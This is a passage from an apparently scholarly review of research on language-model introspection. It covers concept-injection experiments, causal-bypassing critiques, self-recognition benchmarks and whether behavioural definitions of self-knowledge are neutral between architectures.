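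The model also needed preparation to report the injected concept. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two replies seemed to reflect the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as if Opus 4.1 had said it, and used prompts that didn't mention injection. When asked about the word, the model answered that it was an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the model's activations from before the word, it answered that the word was intentional. Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to decide whether it meant to say something. The injection may only have made "bread" seem to fit the conversation, but even then the model's answer depended on activations that don't appear in the transcript.

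### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They measured separately whether the model claims to detect an injection and whether it names the right concept, which Lindsey's main score combines. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the layers they tried, counting only replies clear enough to classify.

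| Model | Claimed detection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The paper is not fully consistent about Qwen. A later comparison gives detection rates of 19.0% to 36.6% for layers 20 to 80, but the lowest and highest rates reported earlier both come from layers in that range. Thirty trials without injection can't rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent, so the lowest detection rates are weak evidence. The highest rates are well above what false alarms could explain. Detection was much more common than correct naming.

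Wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald injected. If the models had partial access to the injected content, one would expect a model with an injected "trumpets" vector to guess something musical.

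Three further experiments separated detection from naming. First, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the concept word, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming at layer 35 from 6.1% to 23.8%, but raised its detection rate by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. Next, they stopped the injection before the reply began. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in a middle or late layer. Finally, they measured how far into the reply guesses appeared. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35.

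Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who invent explanations for their own choices. The injected concept still affects whether the model notices the injection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a simple statistical model that used only the concept vectors explained 44.4% of the variation in Gemma's detection rates across 500 concepts. A model may therefore be more sensitive to some concepts than others without being able to identify them.

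Qwen's detection claims also depended heavily on the wording of the question. At many layers, an injected Qwen claimed that another model had received an injection about as often as it claimed to have received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on layers where it made the claim about itself more often. Even at layer 30, one of the better layers, an injected Qwen said in 29% of trials that the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it claimed to have received an injection itself, so part of the effect remains after this comparison.

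### Causal bypassing

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, an online post by Morris and Plunkett (2025), explains why correct naming is weak evidence. Researchers want an intervention to change an internal state, and that state to cause the model's report about it. But the intervention can instead cause a true report by a route that does not involve that state, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing.

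A bread vector makes a model more likely to say "bread" in almost any context. After writing "The injected thought is about", the model may complete the sentence with "bread" even if it has noticed nothing unusual. The delay before correct guesses fits this explanation, as does the drop in correct naming when the injection stops before the reply.

Detection is harder to explain this way, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of receiving an injection. But a commenter on the post suggested that the vector might incline the model to mention bread, and that claiming to detect a thought about bread would be a convenient way to do so. The commenter compared this to a playwright who has bet that he can work the word "aardvark" into a play and so has a character claim to see one.

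Lindsey tested this possibility by telling Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. This let the model mention bread without claiming an injection, but it still detected injections on 18% of 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports moderate detection and no false alarms in open models even when the prompt rewarded detection and penalised any mention of a concept. These results count against the playwright explanation, though the instructions may not fully counteract the vector's effect.

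*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* tests for bypassing more directly, using states much simpler than concepts. In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B to report how active a given neuron was at a given word. On ordinary text, its reports correlated closely with the true values. The researchers then set the neuron to a random value. A model that was reading the neuron should have reported the new value. For neurons in late layers and words some distance from the question, the reports were unrelated to the new value, because the model had learned to estimate the neuron's usual value from other information correlated with it.

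Training that included these replacement values largely fixed the problem and also improved reports on unfamiliar kinds of text. The researchers argue that a model must succeed on both natural and altered values. Success only on natural values indicates bypassing, while success only on altered values suggests that the model detects anomalies but cannot read its ordinary states. Concept injection tests only altered states, so even a perfect score would not rule out that the model is only detecting anomalies.

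### Ruling out a bias towards "yes"

Injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. The online essay *Introspection or entropy* corrects for this by comparing the question about injection with a factual question whose answer is "no", such as whether the Earth is flat:

score = Δ(detection question) − Δ(factual question)

Δ is the amount by which injection increases the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Δ should be clearly positive for a model that detects injections and about zero for one with a general bias.

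In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) made the same comparison in Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. The shifts on the two kinds of question were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference close to zero, so a "yes" from this model is not evidence of detection. Lindsey found no such bias in Opus 4.1, and Lederman and Mahowald found little in their two large models, so we can't assume that a result from one model holds for another.

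Hahami and colleagues prefer a task that can't be answered with "yes" or "no". They inject a vector into one of several numbered sentences and ask the model which sentence contains the injected thought. With five sentences, Llama 3B chose correctly about 65% of the time and Llama 8B about 88%, compared with 20% for guessing. But these were the best results from many combinations of injection layer and strength. In a version with ten sentences, the 8B model averaged 16.8% over all combinations, compared with 10% for guessing.

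Training on the task raised Llama 1B's average score from 9.6% to 60.6%. The researchers also report that the ability transferred to judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, though the evidence is mixed. The model scored 100% at the best setting, but its average was at most 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked how hard it is to find the altered sentence. They used OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers have released copies from every stage of training. They gave it nine sentences and injected a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector into one of them. They compared the model's answer with that of a probe reading the activations at the last word of the prompt.

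| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the information was easy to read from the activations, but the model could not yet report it. A probe got 37.2% even before training, when the weights were random, because attention passes traces of the altered sentence to later positions whether or not the network has learned anything. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model could learn to report such a trace without any general ability to inspect its own computation. They don't claim that the model uses the same information as their probe.

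They also show how much a negative result can depend on the setting. OLMo's finished base model scored 89.6% when the injection was in the first layer but only 37.7% when it was in layer 6. Its success without chat training is compatible with the failure of Gemma's base model to detect injections, because the tasks differed. Gemma had to decide whether anything had happened, while OLMo only had to choose the most likely sentence. A model can rank the sentences well even if it has no suitable threshold for answering "yes".

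Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, combined detection and location in one test. They injected a vector at one of ten positions or made no change, and the model had to answer with the position's label or "none". They scored only the first token, so the model could not use its own reply as evidence, and they needed no grading model. Averaged across six sets of labels, Qwen3 4B located 54% of injections, Llama 3.1 8B 44% and Gemma 3 12B 66%. The injected concepts had worked well in earlier trials, so these averages overstate performance on concepts in general.

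False alarms depended strongly on the labels. Llama correctly answered "none" on 97% of prompts with no injection when the labels were letters in order, but on only 13% when they were digits in random order. With the shuffled digits, its claims that something had changed were almost no evidence that anything had, even though it still located injections better than chance.

Zou and colleagues also replaced the words at the candidate positions with the concept words and injected nothing. The models then rarely identified those positions, so the concept's appearance in the text could not explain the original result. Injecting random vectors of the same length also failed in this task. Rubin and colleagues had some success with random vectors, possibly because OLMo had no "none" option and had to choose a sentence even when the signal was faint.

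### How the network produces a detection report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how the chat version of Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. It describes internal features, which it calls gates, that promote the answer "No" by default. Other features, in layers soon after the injection, respond to changes in the activations and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different suppressing features, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. The arrangement resembles the one that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found for refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name suppresses a default tendency to decline.

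This explanation would be unnecessary if the concepts Gemma detected merely happened to point in a direction that means "yes". To test this, the team found the direction that best separated the averages of detected and undetected concepts, and swapped the vectors' components along it between the two groups. For concepts Gemma usually detected, the swap lowered the detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping everything except that component lowered it by a similar amount, to 44.4%. For 23.3% of pairs of well-detected concepts, Gemma also detected both the difference between the two vectors and its opposite. A single "yes" direction can't explain this, because the difference and its opposite can't both point towards it.

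Gemma's ability came from the later stages of training. To find out which stage mattered, the researchers tested successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example replies, OLMo still gave more false alarms than correct detections. It first told the two kinds of trial apart after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled which reply counted as better.

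Chat training, which teaches models to deny having thoughts, also seems to discourage correct reports. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, adding a single trained vector to the model's activations increased detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without meaningfully increasing false alarms. The vector was the same on every trial, so it could not have supplied the information about whether there had been an injection. That information must already have been in the network, and the vector helped it reach the answer.

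The team found these features using trained approximations of parts of the network, and these approximations may not match the original computation exactly. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by studying attention heads, the units that carry out attention within each layer. In each of three models, they selected 32 heads in the middle layers, or 3% to 4% of the total, that affected whether the model reported a change. When they copied these heads' outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model reported a position more often. Copying outputs in the other direction made it answer "none" more often.

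One or two heads in a later layer affected which position the model named. These heads attended to the token just after the altered one. When Zou and colleagues redirected that attention to a different candidate, the models most often named the new position, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. The two studies therefore used different methods but found a similar division between detecting a change and identifying what or where it was.

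### Asking after the injection has ended

In most of these experiments the vector is still present while the model answers, so it can influence the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed an opening exchange with a fixed reply. They stopped the injection before asking the model whether it had happened, so the only trace left was in the attention cache.

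When the researchers asked the model directly, the probability of "yes" was about 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. After they added a document that explained how a transformer might use such traces and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Even when the final answer was "no", the researchers could decode strong signs of "yes" from the activations several layers before the output. These signs faded in the last two or three layers, so a test that only collects the model's replies would have missed them.

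The document's being correct does not by itself explain why it helped. This model scored highest, at 84% where chance is 50%, when the prompt contained a vaguely worded question and meaningless filler text. In a smaller test on Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked which of nine concepts they had injected, and measured how much the model's choice revealed:

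I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The mutual information between the injected concept X and the model's choice Y would be log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if the model named nine equally common concepts perfectly, and zero if it chose at random. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits. The model chose "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was the right answer but never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald doubt that this demonstrates recognition, because a trace of programming in the cache could make the model favour the word "programming" without recognising the concept as injected.

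Injection changed the answers to plain factual control questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. But on control questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. The largest change on the question about injection was 39.1 points, but with some prompts the misconception questions changed more than that question did. Injection may therefore raise the probability of "yes" partly by making a model less certain of a "no" that was already uncertain.

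### Predicting and controlling labels made from activations

Researchers can also ask a model about its internal states without altering them. In a study by Ji-An and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues re-examined, a model read short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The researchers labelled each description 0 or 1 according to the model's activations as it read. They then showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new descriptions. Because the labels came from the model's activations, Ji-An and colleagues took success as evidence that the model could monitor those activations.

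Singh and colleagues tested whether the labels could be predicted from the text alone. They trained classifiers on the model's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before any layer processes it. For labels based on the main direction of variation in the activations, these classifiers were at least as accurate as Llama 3.1 8B. Another set of labels came from a probe for ethical violations. When they shuffled the ethical judgements used to train this probe, the new labels still depended on the activations but no longer matched a meaningful distinction in the text. Llama's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always giving the more common label.

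Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study of conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, a model that had learned that Paris is the capital of France would read a text saying that the capital is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured the strength of each belief from the model's activations, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Singh and colleagues gave their classifiers only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the surrounding text.

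| Belief to predict | Llama 3 70B | Classifier for Llama | Gemma 3 27B | Classifier for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model had learned | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| What the text claimed | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers did at least as well as the models in every case, so these tasks provide no evidence of privileged access.

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations, moving them towards a given label when asked. If the examples with label 1 describe kind acts, a model could do this by writing about another kind act, which will produce similar activations. Lindsey's test of control has a related weakness. He told models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, and the activations for aquariums became stronger, but naming aquariums in the instruction could have caused this.

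*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed both clues. Its design follows neurofeedback experiments, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score without knowing how it is calculated. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score. The score came from a probe on the model's activations that measured, for example, how positive the sentence seemed. Neither the sentence nor the instructions revealed what the score measured.

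A more positive reading earned a higher score in some runs, a more negative reading did in others, and scores were random in a control condition. If a model could control the relevant activations, they should have moved in opposite directions in the first two conditions. In the main example, which used neutral sentences from film reviews, the activations became more positive in all three conditions. Across four Llama and Qwen models and three datasets, some differences were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

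This is evidence against reliable control of the kind that Ji-An and colleagues reported, but it doesn't show that the models can't monitor their states. The models had to discover what the score measured as well as change it, and they always chose the most probable token, which left little room for the trial and error that human participants use. A model that fails to control an unnamed state may still have some ability to detect a sudden change.

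### Prompts mistaken for injections

Injection experiments avoid the problem with the label studies, because the text does not reveal whether there was an injection. Singh and colleagues raise a different objection to them. Every injection both alters the model's activations and puts the model in an unusual state, so a model that detects only the unusual state will give the same answers as one that detects the alteration.

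To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations unchanged and instead placed an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X" before the usual question. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting injections at a fair rate and raising few false alarms on ordinary trials. When they could choose only between an injected thought and no intervention, both models also frequently reported these prompts as injections.

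The two-answer choice gave the models no way to report that the prompt was odd, so Singh and colleagues added a third answer for manipulation through the text. With three answers, Llama's accuracy was close to chance and it chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed, although it had largely reproduced Lindsey's result when given only two answers.

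Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity could explain the reports. They don't claim that the models lack introspection, and they accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. A model that confuses two causes of an unusual state may therefore still be detecting the state, just as a person can notice sudden unease without knowing whether it came from a drug or from something they read.

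Zou and colleagues reject the choice between anomaly detection and introspection because they think detecting an internal change can count as introspection under Lindsey's criteria. They held the text fixed, so the only anomaly their models could detect was internal. The models also located the anomaly, which they could not have done from a general impression that something was odd.

This reply works for definitions that require a causal link or privileged access relative to readers of the text. It does not satisfy Singh and colleagues' stricter definition, because the circuits researchers have found may detect only that activations are unusual. It also does not show that these circuits respond to states that arise in ordinary use. A developer who wants a model to report what influenced its answer would need that evidence, since the influence will usually be a normal part of the computation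 and may not register as unusual.

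## Questionnaires, benchmarks and statements made by deployed models

Outsiders can't inject vectors into most commercial chatbots, because the developers don't share the activations. But anyone can ask a chatbot about itself, and researchers have built benchmarks from such questions, making it easy to compare many models. Since nobody has changed the model in a known way, a correct reply could come from the model's own states, from its training or from instructions in the prompt.

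### How the benchmarks are built and scored

An early example is the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024). Some of its questions test whether a model answers as if it were human. Others ask what the model could influence in the physical world, or whether a piece of text comes from training, testing or ordinary use. In another task, the model has to recognise its own writing. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, results on that task were mixed, but some models clearly beat chance. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) notes that success also depended on the prompt.

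*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts many of these questions for a larger benchmark of 14,381 items covering metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The self-awareness part has four tasks.

| Task | Sample item | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge boundary | An expert-level exam question and, in a separate conversation, whether the model can solve it | Share of questions on which the claim matches the result |
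| Minimal self | "Do you need to eat three meals a day to live?" | Share of correct answers |
| Self-recognition | Two continuations of the same opening, one by a person and one by the model | Share of correct attributions |
| Self-image | "What is your favorite ice cream flavor?", asked in ten separate conversations | Agreement among the ten answers |

The minimal-self task shows most clearly why a correct answer reveals little about its source. The published gains over guessing imply that models averaged about 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues suspect that safety training and default system prompts (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) helped. A model that has learned to call itself an AI can use general knowledge about AI to work out that it doesn't need meals.

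The knowledge-boundary score is the raw agreement between a model's claims and its results, so a model that always makes the same claim can score high. The benchmark gives a random baseline of 20.2% for this task, but flipping a coin between "yes" and "no" would match the result half the time.

For self-image, the score for each question is

Σₘ pₘ²

where pₘ is the share of the ten replies that give answer m. Seven replies of "vanilla" and three of "chocolate" score 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. This measures consistency, and there is no true favourite flavour for the answer to match. The score also depends on the sampling temperature, which was 0.7 for models that don't reason before answering. At a temperature of 0, almost any model would repeat itself and score close to 1. The task also sits oddly beside minimal self, since a model that names vanilla ten times gets full marks for answering a personal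 question as a human would.

The metacognition part includes a questionnaire designed for people, in which the model rates 18 statements about itself from 1 ("never") to 5 ("almost always"). One statement concerns recognising and accepting one's limitations. Li and colleagues treat higher ratings as evidence of better metacognition, but they don't check the ratings against the model's behaviour, so a model could score well by praising itself. Across models, questionnaire scores correlated negatively with scores on most other tasks, which is further reason to doubt that the questionnaire measures an ability.

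Another metacognition task asks for a report on reasoning. The model solves a problem that contains irrelevant conditions and then lists the conditions it used. If G is the set of necessary conditions and R is the model's list, the score is

F1 = 2|G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|)

A model that lists all five necessary conditions and two irrelevant ones scores 10/12, or 0.83. The answer key contains the conditions the problem requires, which may not be the ones the model used. Another model could produce the same list by solving the problem, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers predicted the participants' explanations.

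Overall scores for the 18 models ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, with Gemini 2.5 Pro highest. An appendix gives different totals, from 37.8 to 61.2, with DeepSeek R1 narrowly ahead. Its self-awareness scores range from 23.6 for Claude 3 Haiku to 65.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. By the benchmark's own baselines, guessing would earn at least 30 on self-awareness, yet four models score below that, so small differences between models mean little.

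Li and colleagues report that even the weakest of three human groups beat the median model on self-awareness by 50.6%. The comparison omits the tests of minimal self and self-image, which they could not adapt for people. For self-recognition, they assigned every human group 100% because all three participants in a pilot had scored perfectly. The human self-awareness score combines this assumed 100% with results on 15 knowledge-boundary questions.

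Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *From Imitation to Introspection*, tried to make such tests more rigorous by defining ten concepts mathematically before testing ten models. They count a model as aware of its situation if it makes the same decision it would make if told the situation. This condition is purely behavioural, and experimenters can check it by adding a sentence to the prompt. But a model that always behaves the same way would also meet the condition as stated, even if it had no information about its situation, so the test is informative only where being told the situation would change the model's decision.

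### Recognising its own text

A model may pass a self-recognition test by recognising a familiar style, although such tests seem less open to coaching because a developer can't teach a model in advance which of two new texts it wrote. In AwarenessBench, one version of the task labels a human text and a model text as "Entity 1" and "Entity 2", then asks which entity wrote each of two new texts. A model can match the styles without knowing that either entity is itself. The other version asks the model which entity it is. To answer, it needs only to know that it is an AI and to tell AI writing from human writing.

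*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports one of the more positive results. Llama 3.1 70B read one-sentence summaries of news articles, about 30 from each source, and judged whether it had written them. It put the probability that it was the author at 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human ones. On an equal mix of the two, this corresponds to roughly 93% accuracy. However, it was similarly confident that it had written summaries produced by its base version.

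G. also had the chat model write summaries in character. In its ordinary role as an assistant, the model identified as its own 89% of the summaries it had written as a librarian and only 5% of those it had written as a pirate. The same weights had produced both, so the model's judgements depended on the voice of the text rather than on which model wrote it. When a prompt told the model to be a pirate, it readily identified the pirate's text as its own, so if this is self-recognition, the "self" is a character that a prompt can change.

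Models do much worse when they have to distinguish their own text from that of other chatbots. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then asked every model whether it had written each text. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. When they had to name the author from a list of all ten models, their accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% by chance. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of them.

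*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) reports that Claude correctly attributed 79.1% of its own texts, 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's, and takes this as evidence of self-recognition. Claude would produce a similar pattern if it answered "Claude" whenever it was unsure, so judging the result also requires knowing how often it attributed other models' texts to itself.

A better measure gives equal weight to claiming one's own texts and rejecting others':

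balanced accuracy = ½ [P("yes" | own text) + P("no" | another's text)]

A model that always gives the same reply scores 50% on balanced accuracy. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, used this measure to score authorship judgements about computer code written by five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Raw accuracy ranged from 38% to 67%, largely because some models claimed authorship more readily than others. Balanced accuracy ranged only from 49% to 58%.

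Each model then saw its own solution beside another model's. Claude Haiku picked its own 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek V3 but only 31.5% of the time against GPT-5. Its solutions were usually longer than DeepSeek's and shorter than GPT-5's. Across 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one. GPT-5 scored 81.9% against Grok 4 Fast, but always choosing the longer solution would have scored 97.5%.

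To test whether the models relied on such cues, Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments, explanatory text and type labels from the code and renamed local variables. Ten of the twelve results they rechecked fell to chance, and the other two tracked a remaining difference in length. A trained classifier could still identify the author of most solutions, so the code still contained evidence of authorship that the models didn't use. This is strong evidence that surface style explained these models' successes, though it comes from short programs and mostly from small or fast models.

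Newer models are far better at identifying authors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The near-chance results of 2025 are out of date for this kind of question. But the Google model did as well as the Anthropic one on the same texts, so privileged access can explain little of their accuracy. Both were at most 35% accurate on texts from eight other developers, and models usually mistook texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's.

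A model may still carry information about its own text that it doesn't use when asked. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is low when a model is confident about the next token. Five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference. The effect depends on the match between text and model, so a generally predictable style can't explain it. It is not a self-report, though, and an outsider could obtain it by running the same model.

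G. and Lindsey also tested a form of recognition in which style was no help. They asked Llama to think of a food and explain its interest, but began its reply with "Haggis is", words that Llama had written in answer to a different prompt. They then asked Llama whether someone had inserted the opening. In five subject areas where detection was reliable, it gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had.

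After Llama answered, the researchers replaced its attention-cache entries for the user's request with entries from a request to describe haggis. The probability then fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth, although the visible text was unchanged. G. and Lindsey conclude that Llama compares its reply with an intention stored while processing the request. The replacement may instead have made it appear that the user had asked about haggis, so that the opening fitted the question. Either way, the report depended on internal information that a reader of the conversation wouldn't have.

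### What deployed models say about their identity and states

Models sometimes give the wrong name or maker. Most of a model's training text predates its release, so it may contain little about the model and much about its competitors. In Bai and colleagues' study, GPT-5 rejected its own name as a candidate author, writing that "OpenAI's gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real". The models in that study generally identified their family correctly but often not their exact version.

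If a model gives the wrong name for itself, its developer can correct the error by putting the right name in the system prompt or in training examples. After that, a correct answer shows only that the model has the information. Changing the name in the system prompt would show whether the model relies on it. If a Claude model adopts a competitor's name when the prompt supplies one, its earlier correct answers may have depended on the prompt too. A wrong name is also weak evidence that a model lacks access to its internal states, because those states need not identify the company that trained it.

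Reports about internal states are harder to check. Some developers include them in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a model welfare assessment based partly on interviews with the model. Interviews can show whether a model describes its preferences consistently when the wording or the interviewer changes, but not whether the description comes from the states it mentions, because the developer has also trained the model in how to talk about itself. Even a modest or uncertain reply can reflect training. GPT-5 declined to claim one text because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea", which is a general policy about making claims rather than a judgement about who wrote the text.

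A model's statements about what it knows are easier to verify. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only an author's name and asked how well it knew that person. It later identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well, and of fewer than 2% of texts by authors it said it did not know at all. The deployed model therefore reported its own knowledge accurately without special training. This result doesn't establish privileged access, because famous authors have more text online, so an outsider who knew how famous each author was might make similar predictions.

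### Whether a model can report its own architecture

*Architectural Introspection, Hardware Introspection* (2025), an online essay, asks whether a model could report its own design without being told about it. It suggests questions about the number of layers or attention heads, the numerical precision, and whether the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The essay reports no experiment. It points out that people can't discover neurons by introspection, so a model that succeeded would have an ability that humans lack.

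Asking a commercial chatbot about its own architecture is a poor test of self-knowledge, since its training can supply the answer and "transformer" is a good guess. A fair test needs models that differ in design but were trained on the same text, with all descriptions of their own design removed. If some have 24 layers and others 48, always answering "24" will be correct only for the first group. The test also needs a third-party predictor that guesses each model's depth from its ordinary replies, for comparison, since a deeper model may write better and could infer its depth from that.

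Numerical precision is easier to test. A developer can store the same model's weights with 16 bits each or compress them to 4 bits after training, so the model can't have memorised which version is running. If its answers tracked the change better than a predictor given only its text, this would be evidence of privileged access to a fact about its implementation. According to the essay, reports about hardware, such as the type of chip, are much less plausible because it is hard to see how a model would acquire that information.

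A model could also pass a test on some features of its design and fail on others. Numerical precision changes the values that the model computes, so it could leave a trace in the activations. The total number of layers leaves no such trace in an early layer, which does the same computation whether 20 or 40 layers follow it. To report the total, a model would have to learn during training to associate something in its activations with the correct number, and predicting ordinary text does not require that association.

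## Whether one behavioural definition can apply to every architecture

A purely behavioural definition of self-knowledge must treat two models alike if they would give the same outputs to every possible input, even if one is a transformer and the other a recurrent network. This argument for neutrality between architectures is valid, but it does not establish whether matching outputs settle everything a model could know about itself, or whether researchers can run the same tests on both models.

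### Unrolling a recurrent network

A small example shows how two differently built systems can have the same outputs. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, describe a recurrent system with two memory cells, x and y, each holding 0 or 1. At every step the system outputs x, receives an input u and updates its cells:

xₜ₊₁ = yₜ

yₜ₊₁ = xₜ ⊕ uₜ

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. If both cells start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the system runs as follows.

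| Step | x (the output) | y | Input u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | – |

An engineer can unroll the system over three steps by giving each step its own pair of cells, from x₀ and y₀ to x₃ and y₃. The cell y₀ feeds x₁, while x₀ and the first input feed y₁, and later steps follow the same pattern. The resulting network is feedforward because it never overwrites a cell and information flows only forwards. It produces the same outputs as the recurrent system for any three inputs. It can't handle a fourth input without more cells, and a version for 20 steps needs 42 cells, while the recurrent system needs two.

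The same construction works for a recurrent language model if the length of the text is limited, with one copy of the network for each token. More generally, both recurrent and feedforward networks can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes, although the feedforward version often needs many more neurons. But a transformer and a recurrent model trained separately will not have identical outputs. The neutrality argument concerns how a behavioural definition must treat two equivalent models, not whether real models with different architectures will do equally well on tests of self-knowledge.

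### Identical reports that are true of only one model

In the example, the output at each step equals the value that y had one step earlier, so we can read it as a report about the system's own memory, such as "y was 1". This report is always true of the recurrent system. The unrolled network has no single y, so the report is true of it only if "y" refers to a different cell at each step. A third system could store the correct outputs for all eight possible sequences of three inputs and give the same reports, but it would have no cell y for them to describe.

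In a simpler case, a recurrent model and its feedforward equivalent both output "I am a recurrent network", which is true only of the recurrent model. Even the weakest definition, which requires only an accurate self-report, is therefore met by the recurrent model but not the feedforward one, although their outputs are identical.

Two models with the same outputs get the same questions right, would give answers with the same second letter and take the same risks, so their reports about these behaviours are either both true or both false. A behavioural definition is therefore neutral between architectures when it covers a model's knowledge of its own limits and tendencies. To decide whether a report about internal states or architecture is true, a researcher also has to know what is inside the model.

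### Block's lookup table

The system that stores its outputs is a small version of a machine that Block imagines in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After each new sentence, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

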